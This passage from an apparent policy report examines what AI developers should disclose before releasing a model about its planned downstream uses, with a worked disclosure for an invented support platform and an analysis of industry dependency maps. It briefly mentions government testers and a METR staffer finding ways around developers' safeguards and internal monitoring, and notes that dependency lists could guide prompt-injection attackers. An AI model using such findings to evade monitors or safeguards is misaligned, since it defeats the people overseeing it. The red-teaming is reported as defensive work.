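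Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny changes what companies do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found ways around the safeguards, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. In another case, a staff member of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

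In both cases, skilled people could attack a real system. A regulator with a list of forthcoming products can't do that, so the cases are only indirect evidence for disclosing planned uses. Charnock and colleagues also cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. Requiring a company to put its plans in writing before release could have a similar effect, but that is a guess about a different situation.

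The best remedy is to tie the information to a decision that somebody already has to make. Developers who follow the code must explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. If one of those conditions is a customer letting the model control physical equipment, a planned integration with a factory reopens the assessment. Kolt and colleagues propose penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which would make the reports more accurate but would not make regulators read them.

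### The cost of a late correction

If a developer changes a model's safeguards before release, its early partners may have to repeat some tests, but the same change six months later may force every dependent service to repeat them. The damage can also spread beyond the developer's own customers. Cen and colleagues warn that where a few organisations control the flow of models or computing power, a local failure can become a system-wide one. The Fable 5 shutdown came too soon after release to show how far such damage could spread.

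METR's distinction between releasing a model and training one counts against this premise. A developer can stop outsiders from misusing a model through a public API by removing it, but once the model has been trained, a thief can steal its weights for as long as they exist. By this standard, an API release is fairly easy to reverse. A developer could release the model, watch how people use it and correct what goes wrong, and would probably learn more that way than from any forecast.

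METR is writing about misuse, though, and withdrawing a model to stop a criminal also shuts down a clinic's appointment system that relies on it. The developer can reverse its decision in an afternoon, but the clinic spends a month finding a replacement.

The objection still weakens the case for disclosure before release rather than soon after. Corrections become harder as more products and services depend on the model, and few may do so on release day. A report two weeks later would be early enough for many products, but not for models with downloadable weights, which the developer can't recall, or for services that switch to the new model on the first day, as products that use an automatically updated alias may do.

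Waiting for a report also does harm, partly to the same customers. Suppose, in the example of the invented platform, that the developer discovers a fault after release, and each client needs as long to rework its product as it would to switch models. The clients would lose 1,800 client-days in total, the same as for the longest withdrawals. If the developer had corrected the fault before release, the clients would have built on the corrected version and lost none of this time.

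Now suppose that the report takes the developer 20 days of work. Suppose also that the new model would save each client a tenth of a day's work per day, so that each day of delay costs the 200 clients 20 days between them. Let *p* be the probability that the report leads to a correction that would otherwise have come after release, and *d* the number of days the release has to wait. If everybody's days count equally, the report is worth its cost when

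1,800*p* > 20 + 20*d*

With no delay, *p* has to exceed only 1.1%. The threshold rises to 12% with a delay of 10 days and 34% with a delay of 30 days. The cost of writing the report doesn't depend on the number of clients, but the cost of waiting rises with each one. A report that the developer files while the release goes ahead is therefore much easier to justify than one that delays the release.

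The calculation leaves out harm from the fault itself, which for a critical service could matter more than all the rework. Developers may choose not to volunteer such reports, because the developer does the 20 days of work and the saving goes to its customers and their clients.

### Trade secrets and targets

Companies have good reasons to keep their product plans private. Charnock and colleagues, who write about models that AI companies use internally, accept that a report can alert competitors to an entirely new use. Belfield notes that a company may change its schedule to beat a rival's release date. News of planned integrations can also move markets. If a large insurer were about to hand its claims work to a new model, the news could raise the developer's value and lower the current supplier's, and anyone who saw the report early could trade on it.

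The usual answer is to give the details to a regulator in confidence and publish a summary, perhaps after a short delay. Kolt and colleagues call this differential disclosure. Belfield adds that competition law shouldn't be an obstacle when a company tells the public or a government rather than a select group of competitors. Many integrations also become public at launch, since developers like to name their partners in launch posts. A confidential report three weeks earlier would reveal little about them that the company planned to keep secret.

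This answer works less well for plans that belong partly to a customer. A hospital group may have made the developer promise not to reveal the contract, and a voluntary scheme can't override that promise. A legal duty could, but officials would then hold market-sensitive information and would need rules against trading on it. Charnock and colleagues also concede that confidentiality can't protect a company from a regulator who finds its practices worrying, though this is hardly a reason not to tell the regulator.

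The security objection is more serious. A list of critical dependents would show an attacker where one successful prompt injection or stolen password would do the most harm. Keeping the list confidential would reduce this risk, but a central register would still be worth stealing. Kolt and colleagues warn that the intended recipients could misuse it too.

Belfield answers a similar worry about the location of training clusters by observing that the largest sites are becoming obvious anyway. That is only partly true of integrations. Companies advertise that they use a model, but rarely that they have no fallback or that replacing the model would take three months, and an attacker would want to know that.

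It would be safer to keep the names of dependent services separate from the details of their weaknesses. The authority that receives developers' reports could hold the names, and the agency that already protects hospitals or power stations could hold the details of their fallbacks. Kolt and colleagues make a related suggestion, that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies should receive the information relevant to their fields. Complete secrecy would also have a drawback, because the people who run a critical service can't prepare to lose a model they don't know they depend on.

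### When to disclose

Tying disclosure to release is convenient because developers already test their models and write system cards at that point, but it has serious downsides. Companies are usually in a hurry to launch, and staff are under pressure to finish anything that blocks a launch, even if they do it badly. Safety researchers then lose time to paperwork in the weeks when they have the least to spare. A release deadline also encourages the belief that danger begins at release, even though employees may already have used the model for months and a thief could have stolen it. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own use never has to make the disclosure.

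Reporting every quarter, or within about a month of a release, would ease the deadline pressure. But some reports would then arrive after the risk had begun, so what a company had learned about its last model would have to serve as evidence about the next. That is tolerable while progress is fairly gradual and companies build in enough safety margin for models several months ahead. If AI began to speed up AI research greatly, the reports would have to come more often. Setting an earlier deadline, at the start of internal use, would make the rush worse, and companies would resist revealing models they hadn't announced.

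Only part of this argument applies to downstream use. Internal misuse and theft are good reasons to report a model's capabilities and security early, but no customer depends on a model that only the developer's staff can use. The point about haste applies fully, because a sales team that has to list integrations during launch week will probably copy the list from the press release.

Belfield wants companies to share some information even earlier, before and during training. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024, which include assessing risks at those stages where appropriate. He suggests that companies tell governments when they expect training to begin and end, how much computing power they will use and how capable they expect the model to be. Governments had previously learned of new models from company blog posts. With earlier notice, official testers could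 keep staff free and public services could prepare. METR also wants earlier testing and more openness about unreleased models, because theft, internal misuse and harmful behaviour by the model can happen before release.

Early notice would reveal little about where people will use the model, since a developer in the middle of training has few firm product plans. The expected release date could still help companies that build on the developer's models, because a company that knows a new model is due in the spring can avoid rebuilding its product around the old one in February. Competitors would find the date just as useful, which is why Belfield wants the benefit of publishing it weighed against the commercial cost.

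For planned uses, the realistic choice is between three triggers:

| When the developer reports | What it catches in time | What it misses or catches late | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | Products and partners ready for the first day | Everything customers build afterwards | Rushed work in launch week |
| At fixed intervals | Gradual growth in use, including use of older models | An integration that starts just after a report | Dependence can form between reports |
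| When a large new integration is coming | The uses most likely to matter | Indirect use that the developer can't see | Somebody has to define "large" |

Under fixed intervals, the wait between a model's release and the next report can vary a lot. If reports were due on the last day of each calendar quarter, Astra's release on September 3 would have come 27 days before the next report. For a model released on October 1, the wait would have been 91 days, long enough for even the slow clients in the invented example to build a product around it.

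A trigger based on large integrations avoids that wait but needs a threshold. A threshold based on the number of requests will miss the treatment plant with a dozen operators. Criticality and replacement time would be better measures, but the developer has to get them from the customer. OpenAI's late appendix on its always-on agents shows that a company can report a new use when it arises, at least for its own products.

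The European code combines all three. A developer reports by the time it puts the model on the EU market, and updates the report if the model's use or integrations change enough to undermine the developer's case for accepting the risks. It also updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The European Commission's text allows the first full report to come up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer provides an interim version. That version must justify the release, but it need not contain the general description of expected use. The office could therefore receive that description three weeks after people have started using the model.

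A mixture of disclosure before release and regular reports afterwards seems right. Before release, developers should report the few uses that involve critical services or can't easily be undone, which they will usually have agreed well before launch week. Later integrations of the same kind should trigger a new report. Everything else can wait for the next regular one.

### Who should receive the information

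A regulator has the strongest claim to confidential plans because it is one of the few bodies that could compare reports from several developers and notice, for instance, that most of the hospitals in a region were about to adopt the same model. Kolt and colleagues would have developers report current and anticipated applications only to government, but share information about risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well. The argument for reporting plans to government depends on developers knowing things others don't, and also on disclosure changing decisions. Kolt and colleagues say the recipient should have good security, technical competence, independence and the authority to respond. Giving the plans to a regulator that lacks these qualities would increase the risk of a leak with little benefit.

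The premises that matter most to downstream developers are that risk depends on the setting and that late corrections are expensive. A company building a browser agent needs to know whether anyone has tested the model in a browser and when the model might change. It doesn't need to know what the model developer's other customers are planning, so most trade-secret objections don't apply.

Operators of critical services have the most to lose from a late correction, and they are the hardest to reach when they depend on the model indirectly. The developer can identify the platform it supplies, and the platform can identify a hospital among its clients. Either the platform or a regulator that has heard from both the developer and the platform can then warn the hospital. Telling a hospital about its own dependence gives an attacker very little, provided that the hospital isn't also told which other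 organizations depend on the model.

The public has a weaker claim to advance notice, because few people could act on the name of a forthcoming customer, but they could use broader information. Belfield mentions schools, universities and job centres among the institutions that could prepare for a new model if they knew it was coming. Published test results for each main type of use would help buyers without revealing anyone's plans. The European code provides for public summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it lets companies remove sensitive commercial information.

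Confidential reporting also makes it hard to tell whether a regulator is doing its job. If officials received forty reports and acted on none, nobody outside the regulator would know. Without naming customers, they could publish how many reports they received and how many led to a new test, a stronger safeguard or a later release. Those figures would also begin to supply the evidence that the argument for disclosure most lacks.

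## What a pre-release disclosure should contain

A disclosure should include a fact about planned uses if it could change someone's decision. A developer could send a regulator two thousand customer names and still omit that a pharmacy's AI assistant can change orders without anyone's approval. The developer should be only as precise as the decision requires, because exact figures that nobody needs put the developer and its customers at risk for no benefit.

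### Planned, intended, permitted and foreseeable use

A planned use is one a particular organisation has arranged, usually with a contract or a launch date. An intended use is one the developer designed and tested the model for. A permitted use is one the developer's terms allow. A foreseeable use is one a sensible person would expect, whether or not anybody wants it.

Suppose one of the hypothetical support platform's 200 clients is a pharmacy that plans to use the model from release day to tell customers where their prescriptions are and rebook deliveries. The developer intended the model for customer support in general, so an insurer's helpline would also be an intended use, although no insurer has signed up. The terms also permit the pharmacy's manager to write staff rotas with the model, although nobody designed it for that or plans to use it that way. A customer will eventually ask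 the delivery assistant whether she can take ibuprofen with her new tablets. The terms forbid medical advice without a professional's review, but anyone who has worked in a pharmacy could foresee the question.

It makes sense for the developer to list planned uses one by one, describe intended uses in categories and attach the terms, because a list of everything the terms permit would be almost endless. The developer can then add the few foreseeable uses that could do serious harm, and explain what the model or the product does about each. If the developer listed only planned uses, the regulator would read about deliveries and might never ask whether anyone had tested the question about ibuprofen.

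The wording of a disclosure form affects what developers report. The European code of practice asks how people are "expected" to use a model, and a developer who reads that as "planned" could leave out the ibuprofen question in good faith.

### The developer's own products and its partners

A developer can describe its own forthcoming products more precisely than anyone else's, because it knows what they do, roughly when they will launch, and whether they are finished or only under discussion. Testers mostly need to know what the product does, because an always-on agent needs different tests from a chat window. Competitors would also want this information, so the public version of the disclosure could give only a category, such as "an agent that reads and sends email", and the confidential version could include the name and launch date.

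Officials can make some decisions with very little detail. Kolt and colleagues suggest asking developers whether they intend a model for offensive or defensive cyber operations, and whether its expected users are laypeople or a particular community of biology researchers. A one-line answer is enough for officials to decide which specialists should look at the model, and a competitor would learn almost nothing from it.

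Officials need customers' names to decide who gets early access, because they can't approve individual customers from a range or a category. In June 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol first to about 20 partners that the US government had approved, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

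That episode also points to the risk that officials who approve customers one at a time will favour the government's friends and shut out its critics. Developers and their customers have some reason to worry, because a court found that the Department of War had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. Requiring officials to give a reason for each refusal would help.

In an ordinary release, the developer can name its resellers and the companies that have signed agreements, but not the API customers who will start using the model on release day. Resellers are easy to disclose because they advertise the model themselves, and nine developers had already disclosed their top five distribution channels when *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) assessed them.

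A partner's name is of little use in a disclosure without a description of how the partner will use the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* names Jump Trading, Balyasny and Box as users of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The first two are investment firms, and a model that summarises company accounts for them is much less risky than one that places trades. Before launch, it could be enough to tell the public how many partners there are and what they will use the model for. The developer can name the partners at launch if they agree.

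### Sectors, countries and reach

Officials need to know which sectors the release will affect so they can decide which specialist regulator to inform. A category is enough if it is narrow. "Finance" covers both a chatbot that gives a bank's opening hours and a system that rejects loan applications. "Decisions on loans to individuals" is specific enough for officials to identify the right regulator.

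Narrow categories can reveal who the customers are, though. A developer that publishes "one hospital group in Malta" has more or less named the group. Publishing sectors and countries separately makes customers harder to identify, and the developer can still give the regulator the combined list.

"Country" is also ambiguous, because it could mean where a customer has its offices, where its users are, or which passports they hold. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). The June order against Fable 5 instead restricted access by nationality and, as Anthropic pointed out, covered its own foreign staff. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that such a restriction can also apply to a company whose foreign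 employees use the model indirectly through an internal tool.

A list of countries would not have helped Anthropic comply with that order. A developer should state what it means by "country" and whether it can block access on that basis. If it can't check nationality, officials should know, before they write an order, that a ban on foreigners will cut off everyone.

An order of magnitude is usually enough for reach. Whether a model will serve two million people or three million shouldn't change how much notice the developer gives, and an exact forecast would reveal its expected sales to investors and rivals. The developer should give separate figures for the organisations it deals with and for those further down the chain, which Cen and colleagues include among "descendants". It can often only guess the second figure, though it may know the first almost exactly. In the invented example, the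 figures are 1 and 200. The developer should also state what period the estimate covers and how it defines a user.

### Permissions and safeguards

The best questions about the permissions a model will have in each product come from work on models that AI companies use internally. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model can run commands or change code, at what privilege level, and whether it can widen its own access. Charnock and colleagues ask whether models generally work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days.

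These answers help a tester decide which attacks to try and a buyer decide which actions should need a person's approval. Four levels of autonomy would be enough for most purposes: the model reads, drafts, acts after approval, or acts alone. The confidential version should add the limits, such as the largest refund the model can issue without approval.

A developer knows the exact permissions in its own products, but partners set the permissions in theirs and can change them the day after release. The disclosure should therefore also record who controls the permissions. Publishing them product by product would be a mistake, because it would show thieves which products move money without approval.

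A disclosure should list safeguards separately for each channel, since the same model can have different protections depending on how people reach it. Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, are an example. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* reports that Fable 5's protections included monitoring and compulsory 30-day data retention. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that most customers have to pass one of Anthropic's verification programmes to use the later Mythos 5.2.

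A developer could publish a table with a row for each channel, a column for each safeguard, and "yes", "no" or "not known" in each cell. A buyer could then check whether the published test results apply to the channel it plans to use. The table would also show what is unclear, such as whether OpenAI monitors Astra in other companies' clouds.

The grid reveals little to an attacker as long as it stays at that level of detail. Charnock and colleagues distinguish training that shapes how a model behaves from safeguards that catch particular violations. A company can usually describe its training methods without exposing a weakness, but the details of a filter or monitor might help someone get past it. Those details, and the tests a safeguard failed, belong in the confidential version.

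### Switching, notice and withdrawal

A developer knows which of its own apps will switch to the new model and which aliases will point to that model. It can also count the accounts that called each alias last month, but it has to ask customers whether they plan to switch manually.

The makers of those products need the name of the alias, the date of the switch, and an exact list of changes that could break their code. TecAdmin reports, for example, that Fable 5.2 returns an error if a product tries to force it to use a tool. Publishing such a list does almost no harm, and the makers don't need to know who else is switching.

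After the Fable 5 suspension, National Law Review advised companies to check their aliases, routing rules and fallback settings for anything that still pointed to the suspended models. It said integrations that automatically adopt the latest model were especially exposed. Companies could do the same check before a release, when they are under less pressure. A regulator needs only a rough count of the products that use an alias, unless one of them is a critical service that should be warned.

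The withdrawal plan should also cover each channel separately. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian account of the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic told developers that new sessions in its own products would run on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, sessions already open on Fable 5 would end in an error, and API requests for the model would fail. People starting new sessions in Anthropic's apps got a substitute automatically, but product makers had to arrange their own. If they had known this before release, they could have built the fallback in advance.

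If a notice period is given as a range, such as 30 to 90 days, anyone who runs a critical service has to plan for the shortest period. According to TecAdmin, Fable 5.2 will be retired no earlier than November 9, 2027, exactly a year after its release. That is a useful minimum for customers planning around Anthropic's own schedule, but it can't protect them from another government order.

Disclosing how much notice a developer will give before shutting down a model creates little security risk. The developer's main objection will be that it has to keep running a model it might prefer to shut down. It can offer a shorter notice period, which customers can consider when choosing a supplier.

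### What published proposals ask for

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers document each model, including those still in development, with its "intended uses, ecosystem dependencies (e.g., compute sponsors, API access), and model maintenance plan". They don't define ecosystem dependencies, and their examples leave it unclear who depends on whom. A compute sponsor is a company that the developer depends on. "API access" could mean the model's access to outside services it needs, or the access that other companies need to the model. A developer could therefore complete this entry honestly without listing any services that depend on the model.

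Kolt and colleagues' entry for "current and anticipated applications" is closer to what a regulator needs. It covers the domains where people use or will use the model, the tasks it does there, and usage trends. That would include the pharmacy's sector and task, but not its permissions or replacement time. The EU's Model Documentation Form has a similar limit, since it covers intended uses and the kinds of system a model can go into. Kolt and colleagues also leave open whether developers should report a set number of days before or after release, or when a model reaches some threshold of capability or risk.

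*Model Maps* (2026) calls for disclosure of a model's upstream inputs, including the web data, datasets, benchmarks, models and APIs used to make it. It applies the method to 15 families of models. If every company that built a new model on someone else's published such a map, the original developer would appear in many of them, and a researcher could work out part of its downstream use. But the maps cover how a company made a model, so they would miss the many products that only call an existing one.

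In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a progress report for Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya describe a practice in which developers, after releasing a model, share information on its downstream applications and its use by country, sector and purpose, including high-risk uses. In November 2024 they looked for these practices at 12 organisations. None had created tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders. Few reported usage statistics or downstream applications, and some of those did so only in part. The survey is about two years old, so practice may have improved.

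Pratt and Tanjaya's proposal covers past use, so it can't replace a disclosure before release, but it could make one much more accurate. The last model's use by sector is probably the best forecast of where the next one will be used, and a developer who has never collected those figures has to guess. Pratt and Tanjaya left updates and decommissioning out of their list to keep the project manageable, so a developer who followed it would publish nothing about notice or withdrawal.

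Charnock and colleagues have the most detailed list, though it covers only internal models. It has 15 questions in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Several adapt well to outside use:

| Question about internal use | Version for outside use | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of task does the model do? | Which products will it run in, and what will it do there? | The developer has to ask its customers |
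| How long does it work without human steering? | The same, for each product | The product maker decides, and may change its mind |
| Which safety mitigations are in place? | Which safeguards apply in each channel? | Resellers and product makers may add or remove some |
| Who has access? | Which groups of customers get which version? | Many users are customers of customers |
| Which uses does the company prohibit? | Which uses do the terms prohibit? | The developer has less power to enforce the rule |
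| What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | None | The question concerns how the company builds its next model |

For companies that won't answer all 15 questions, Charnock and colleagues prioritise four, which cover the worrying behaviours a company watches for, the gap between its internal and public models, its safety mitigations, and human review of the training process. The question about which tasks the models do is not among the four. Leaving it out may be reasonable inside an AI company, where the work of most concern is AI research itself. For outside use, it has to come near the top, because a pharmacy and a poster shop may use the same model.

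The rules for updating a report also need adjustment. Delaney and colleagues count it as a minor change when a company adds a single tool to a system it has already assessed, so the update can wait for the next quarterly report. But in a customer's product, one added tool can turn an assistant that explains the refund policy into one that issues refunds. For outside use, whether an update can wait should depend on what the new tool lets the model do.

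The workload will also follow a different pattern. Charnock and colleagues expect a company to do most of the work once, when it first inventories its internal models. An inventory of outside uses, however, goes out of date whenever a customer changes its product, and nobody is obliged to tell the developer. Neither proposal covers replacement time or notice to customers, presumably because a company that withdraws a model from its own staff can plan the move itself.

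Delaney and colleagues' general standards for a report apply almost unchanged to a disclosure of planned uses. Developers should state their uncertainty, give the best arguments against their own conclusions, and write more when the risk has grown more. They should also explain what they leave out, so that readers can tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. An empty box could mean that there is no such product, that the developer never asked, or that it would rather not answer, so the form should require the developer to choose between "none", "not known" and "withheld".

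Delaney and colleagues would also let companies redact the public summary and put details about insider threats in a separate confidential annex. The same arrangement would work for a hospital's fallback plans.

### A completed disclosure for the invented platform

In this invented example, the support platform's 200 clients now use an older model from the same developer. The new model is due in three weeks. The 150 clients that use the platform only for simple replies will switch on release day, and the 50 that connect it to their order systems will switch 30 days later, after testing. The developer publishes one version of the disclosure and files the confidential version with a regulator, which might keep it in a model registry.

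| Item | Public version | Confidential version |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own products | None at release; later plans withheld | None at release. A meeting assistant for small firms is in development, about four months away |
| Partners and resellers | One customer support platform; no resellers | The platform's name and contact details. The platform holds the list of 200 clients and will supply it on request |
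| Sectors | Retail, travel, pharmacy | 170 shops, 27 travel firms, 3 pharmacies |
| Countries, by client's head office | European Union, United States | 140 in the EU, 60 in the US. The developer can block a client by country but can't check any user's nationality |
| Expected reach in the first year | 100 to 1,000 businesses; 1 to 10 million people | 150 businesses on release day and 200 after 30 days; about 2 million people, on the platform's own estimate, which could be wrong by half |
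| Permissions and autonomy | Replies to customers; for some clients, also changes orders | 150 clients: replies only. 50 clients: the model cancels orders and pays refunds of up to €100 alone, and staff approve anything larger. The platform controls these settings |
| Safeguards in this channel | Filter for medical questions: yes. Logs kept for 30 days: yes. Monitoring by the developer: yes | The filter missed 4 of 200 test questions about combining medicines. The developer will retest it before release |
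| Foreseeable use of concern | Customers may ask for medical advice; the assistant should refer them to a pharmacist | The same, with the test questions and the answers that got through |
| Products that will switch | The platform's existing assistants, from release day | 150 on release day, 50 after 30 days of testing |
| Notice, rollback and withdrawal | At least 30 days' notice of a planned withdrawal. The older model stays available for 90 days after release | Any client can return to the older model in 1 day. After day 90, 150 clients need 2 days to replace the model and 50 need 30 days. The pharmacies' fallbacks are in an annex for the health agency only |
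| Not known | Whether clients will use the assistants for anything besides support | The same; the developer has asked the platform and had no answer yet |

The confidential version lets the regulator see that withdrawing the new model would disrupt clients far more once the older model is gone, which the number of clients and the name of the platform would not have revealed. Suppose the developer had to withdraw the new model without warning and could not restore it for at least 30 days. In the first 30 days after release, only the 150 fast clients would be using it, and each would lose a day going back to the older model, for a total of 150 client-days. From then until day 90, all 200 clients would lose a day each. After day 90, the older model would no longer be available, and the loss would rise to 1,800 client-days, almost all of it borne by the 50 slow clients.

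The regulator could ask the developer to keep the older model running for longer. Or the platform could have the slow clients spend 30 days preparing a substitute from another developer before day 90. If they could then switch in a day, the loss from a withdrawal after day 90 would be 150 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 350 client-days. The three pharmacies should probably go first.

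## Mapping downstream use from public sources

A regulator who holds the confidential version of the invented disclosure can look up the platform and ask for its client list. Everyone else has to reconstruct a model's downstream use from what companies publish, such as press releases, product pages and the labels on downloadable models. Researchers who do this usually record their findings as a dependency graph.

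### Nodes, edges and descendants

A dependency graph is a set of nodes with arrows, called directed edges, between them. A node can be an organisation, a model, a dataset or a product, and an arrow runs from a supplier to whoever or whatever uses the supply. If *E* is the set of arrows and (*u*, *v*) is an arrow from *u* to *v*, the descendants of *u* at one step are

*C*(*u*) = {*v* : (*u*, *v*) ∈ *E*}

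The descendants of *u* within two steps are *C*(*u*) together with *C*(*v*) for every *v* in *C*(*u*). In the invented example, the support platform is one step from the developer and the platform's 200 clients are two steps away, so the developer has 201 descendants within two steps.

*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to general-purpose AI models. By March 16, 2023, it covered 262 datasets, models and applications, and 356 dependencies between them. One chain ran from the API for GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, through Microsoft 365 Copilot to Microsoft Word. A regulator could use a chain like that to see which products would be affected if OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.

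Only 70 of the 262 nodes were applications, though. Contributors had to enter each one by hand, and a maintainer reviewed it. Bommasani and colleagues used the term "dark matter" for assets that must exist but that the public knows almost nothing about. Their example was the data behind GPT-4, but the term also suits a product whose maker won't reveal which model it uses.

Larger projects have since adopted the approach. Two of the five authors, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, worked with Cen and colleagues on a map of the whole AI industry. *Model Maps* adapts the graph to trace how companies made particular models.

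### From search results to a network

Cen and colleagues automated the work and made organisations the nodes instead of models and products. This let them cover far more of the industry, but a bank with forty AI tools becomes a single node, and an arrow from OpenAI to the bank no longer identifies the model or the tool.

They began with 36 organisations that supply large models, from OpenAI and Google to smaller firms such as LightOn. For each one, software ran eight Google searches for every month since November 2022, combining the developer's name with words such as "partnership", "agreement", "deal" and "licensing". Two searches covered the whole web, and the other six covered TechCrunch, VentureBeat and Yahoo Finance. The software kept at most 15 results from each broad search and five from each of the others, or 60 per developer per month. Because the limit is the same for every developer,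 the map probably misses a larger share of OpenAI's ties than of LightOn's. The search words are also more likely to find announcements of deals than product pages that mention a model in passing.

Next, the software opened each page and saved its text, trying up to three times if it failed. Paywalls, login screens and tools that block automated visitors kept it out of some sites.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read each document twice, independently. Each time it listed pairs of related organisations, with a one-sentence description and a supporting passage for each pair. It then labelled each relationship's type, direction and status. The most important type for downstream use is provision, in which one organisation supplies goods, services or access to another.

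After discarding unclear and irrelevant rows, Cen and colleagues had 100,079 relationships and 15,406 names, many of them variants of one another. They merged the names and removed organisations that appeared too rarely:

| Stage | Organisations left |
|---|---|
| Names as the documents give them | 15,406 |
| After software matched similar spellings | 12,907 |
| After grouping related names, such as DeepMind and Gemini under Google | 9,699 |
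| After dropping organisations that appear in fewer than three rows | 4,520 |

The final network has 37,472 edges between these 4,520 organisations. An edge is one type of relationship between two organisations in one month, so a long relationship produces many edges. Microsoft and OpenAI account for at least 134, because documents link them through investment in 48 separate months, partnership in 47 and provision in 39.

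The three-row rule guards against organisations that the language model misread or invented, but it removed more than half of the organisations left after the names were merged. An organisation mentioned once in one article will usually produce only two rows, one from each reading, so the rule usually removes it. This matters little for a study of who dominates the industry, but it could remove the water company or small hospital that someone looking for dependents most needs to find. The public dataset is not filtered this way, so it is the better place to look for dependents.

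### Counting OpenAI's descendants

If only established provision counts, OpenAI has 852 descendants within two steps. Comparing it with other suppliers shows why this isn't the number of organisations that depend on its models:

| Supplier | Direct connections, in either direction | Descendants within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 426 | 1,019 |
| OpenAI | 311 | 852 |
| Anthropic | 236 | 924 |
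| Mistral AI | 124 | 896 |
| Together AI | 78 | 877 |

Together AI has a quarter as many connections as OpenAI but more descendants, probably because all the customers of a giant such as Microsoft count as descendants of any company that supplies it with anything. The count covers every kind of provision that Cen and colleagues kept, including software and computing power as well as models.

Restricting the graph to models doesn't solve the problem. Cen and colleagues drew a small tree showing who supplies models to whom, starting from OpenAI and passing through Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. They describe 16 ties at the second step, none of which mentions an OpenAI model. For example, Snowflake gets Google's Gemini 3 from Google Cloud, and the carmaker Omoda & Jaecoo uses ByteDance's own Seed model in its dashboard. If OpenAI withdrew all its models, both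 products could continue unchanged. The tree is an illustration, not a random sample, but it shows that a company can be linked to a developer through two genuine ties without depending on that developer's models at all.

The map can also make an indirect dependent look direct. According to the description in the dataset, ByteDance reached OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence, but the map's arrow runs straight from OpenAI to ByteDance. A planner who followed only the arrows wouldn't know that Microsoft could also interrupt the service.

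The count of 852 omits some real uses because the dataset labels them differently. For example, IBM agreed in August 2026 to build GPT-5.6 and other OpenAI products into its consulting platform, and the dataset classes this as a partnership. Another label, "one-sided dependency", covers companies that build on or embed another's product, and its arrow runs the opposite way, from the dependent to the supplier. Because the count leaves out both labels, it is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of OpenAI's dependents. To find indirect dependents, a researcher has to read the descriptions and check that the same model passes through both steps.

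### Concentration among model suppliers

The map gives a better picture of how much the industry relies on a few suppliers. Cen and colleagues measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. If *s* is each company's share of the ties, the index is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The index equals 1 if one company has everything and 1/*n* if *n* companies have equal shares, so its reciprocal is the number of equal companies that would produce the same concentration. The part of the network that concerns AI models has 1,204 companies and an index of 0.036, equivalent to about 28 equal companies. The best-connected tenth hold 84.6% of the ties. Chips and computing power are even more concentrated, equivalent to about 18 equal companies.

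These shares are based on relationships in public documents, not on sales or users. The searches started with 36 model suppliers, so the relationships found were bound to cluster around them, and journalists write more about OpenAI than about LightOn. Cen and colleagues still expect that shares based on revenue would be even more concentrated, which seems likely.

Cen and colleagues also look for chokepoints by dividing the network into clusters of organisations that share many neighbours. Among model relationships, OpenAI has ties to 213 organisations outside its own cluster, more than any other company, followed by Google with 177 and Anthropic with 168. They conclude that the network is sensitive to the failure of such companies. This is a reasonable warning about where trouble could spread, but it doesn't show how much trouble there would be, because the network doesn't record how critical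 each tie is or how long it would take to replace.

### How much to trust a single tie

To test the language model's work, Cen and colleagues drew 50 relationships at random and checked five fields against the source: the article's title, the two names, the type and the status. All five were right in 45 cases. In one, the model had marked an investment as proposed when the article described a completed deal. The other four couldn't be checked because two links were dead, one page no longer contained the passage, and one was in Russian.

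One error in 46 checkable cases is a good result, but with a sample this small, the true error rate could be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence. The check didn't cover the direction of each relationship, so it would have missed cases where supplier and dependent were reversed. It also couldn't find relationships that the language model had missed. At least three of the 50 sampled relationships were of kinds that the filtered network excludes, such as competition between two companies, so the result applies more to the wider dataset than to the 852 descendants.

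A row can match its source and still be wrong, because companies exaggerate in press releases and journalists make mistakes. Comparing documents can reveal such problems, but about 80.1% of the ties in the filtered network rest on one document, 11.6% on two and 8.3% on three or more. The Nvidia investment in OpenAI reported in February 2026 appears in 31 documents, some of which mention up to $100 billion and others roughly $20 billion. A reader with only one of these documents might not know that the amount is in dispute.

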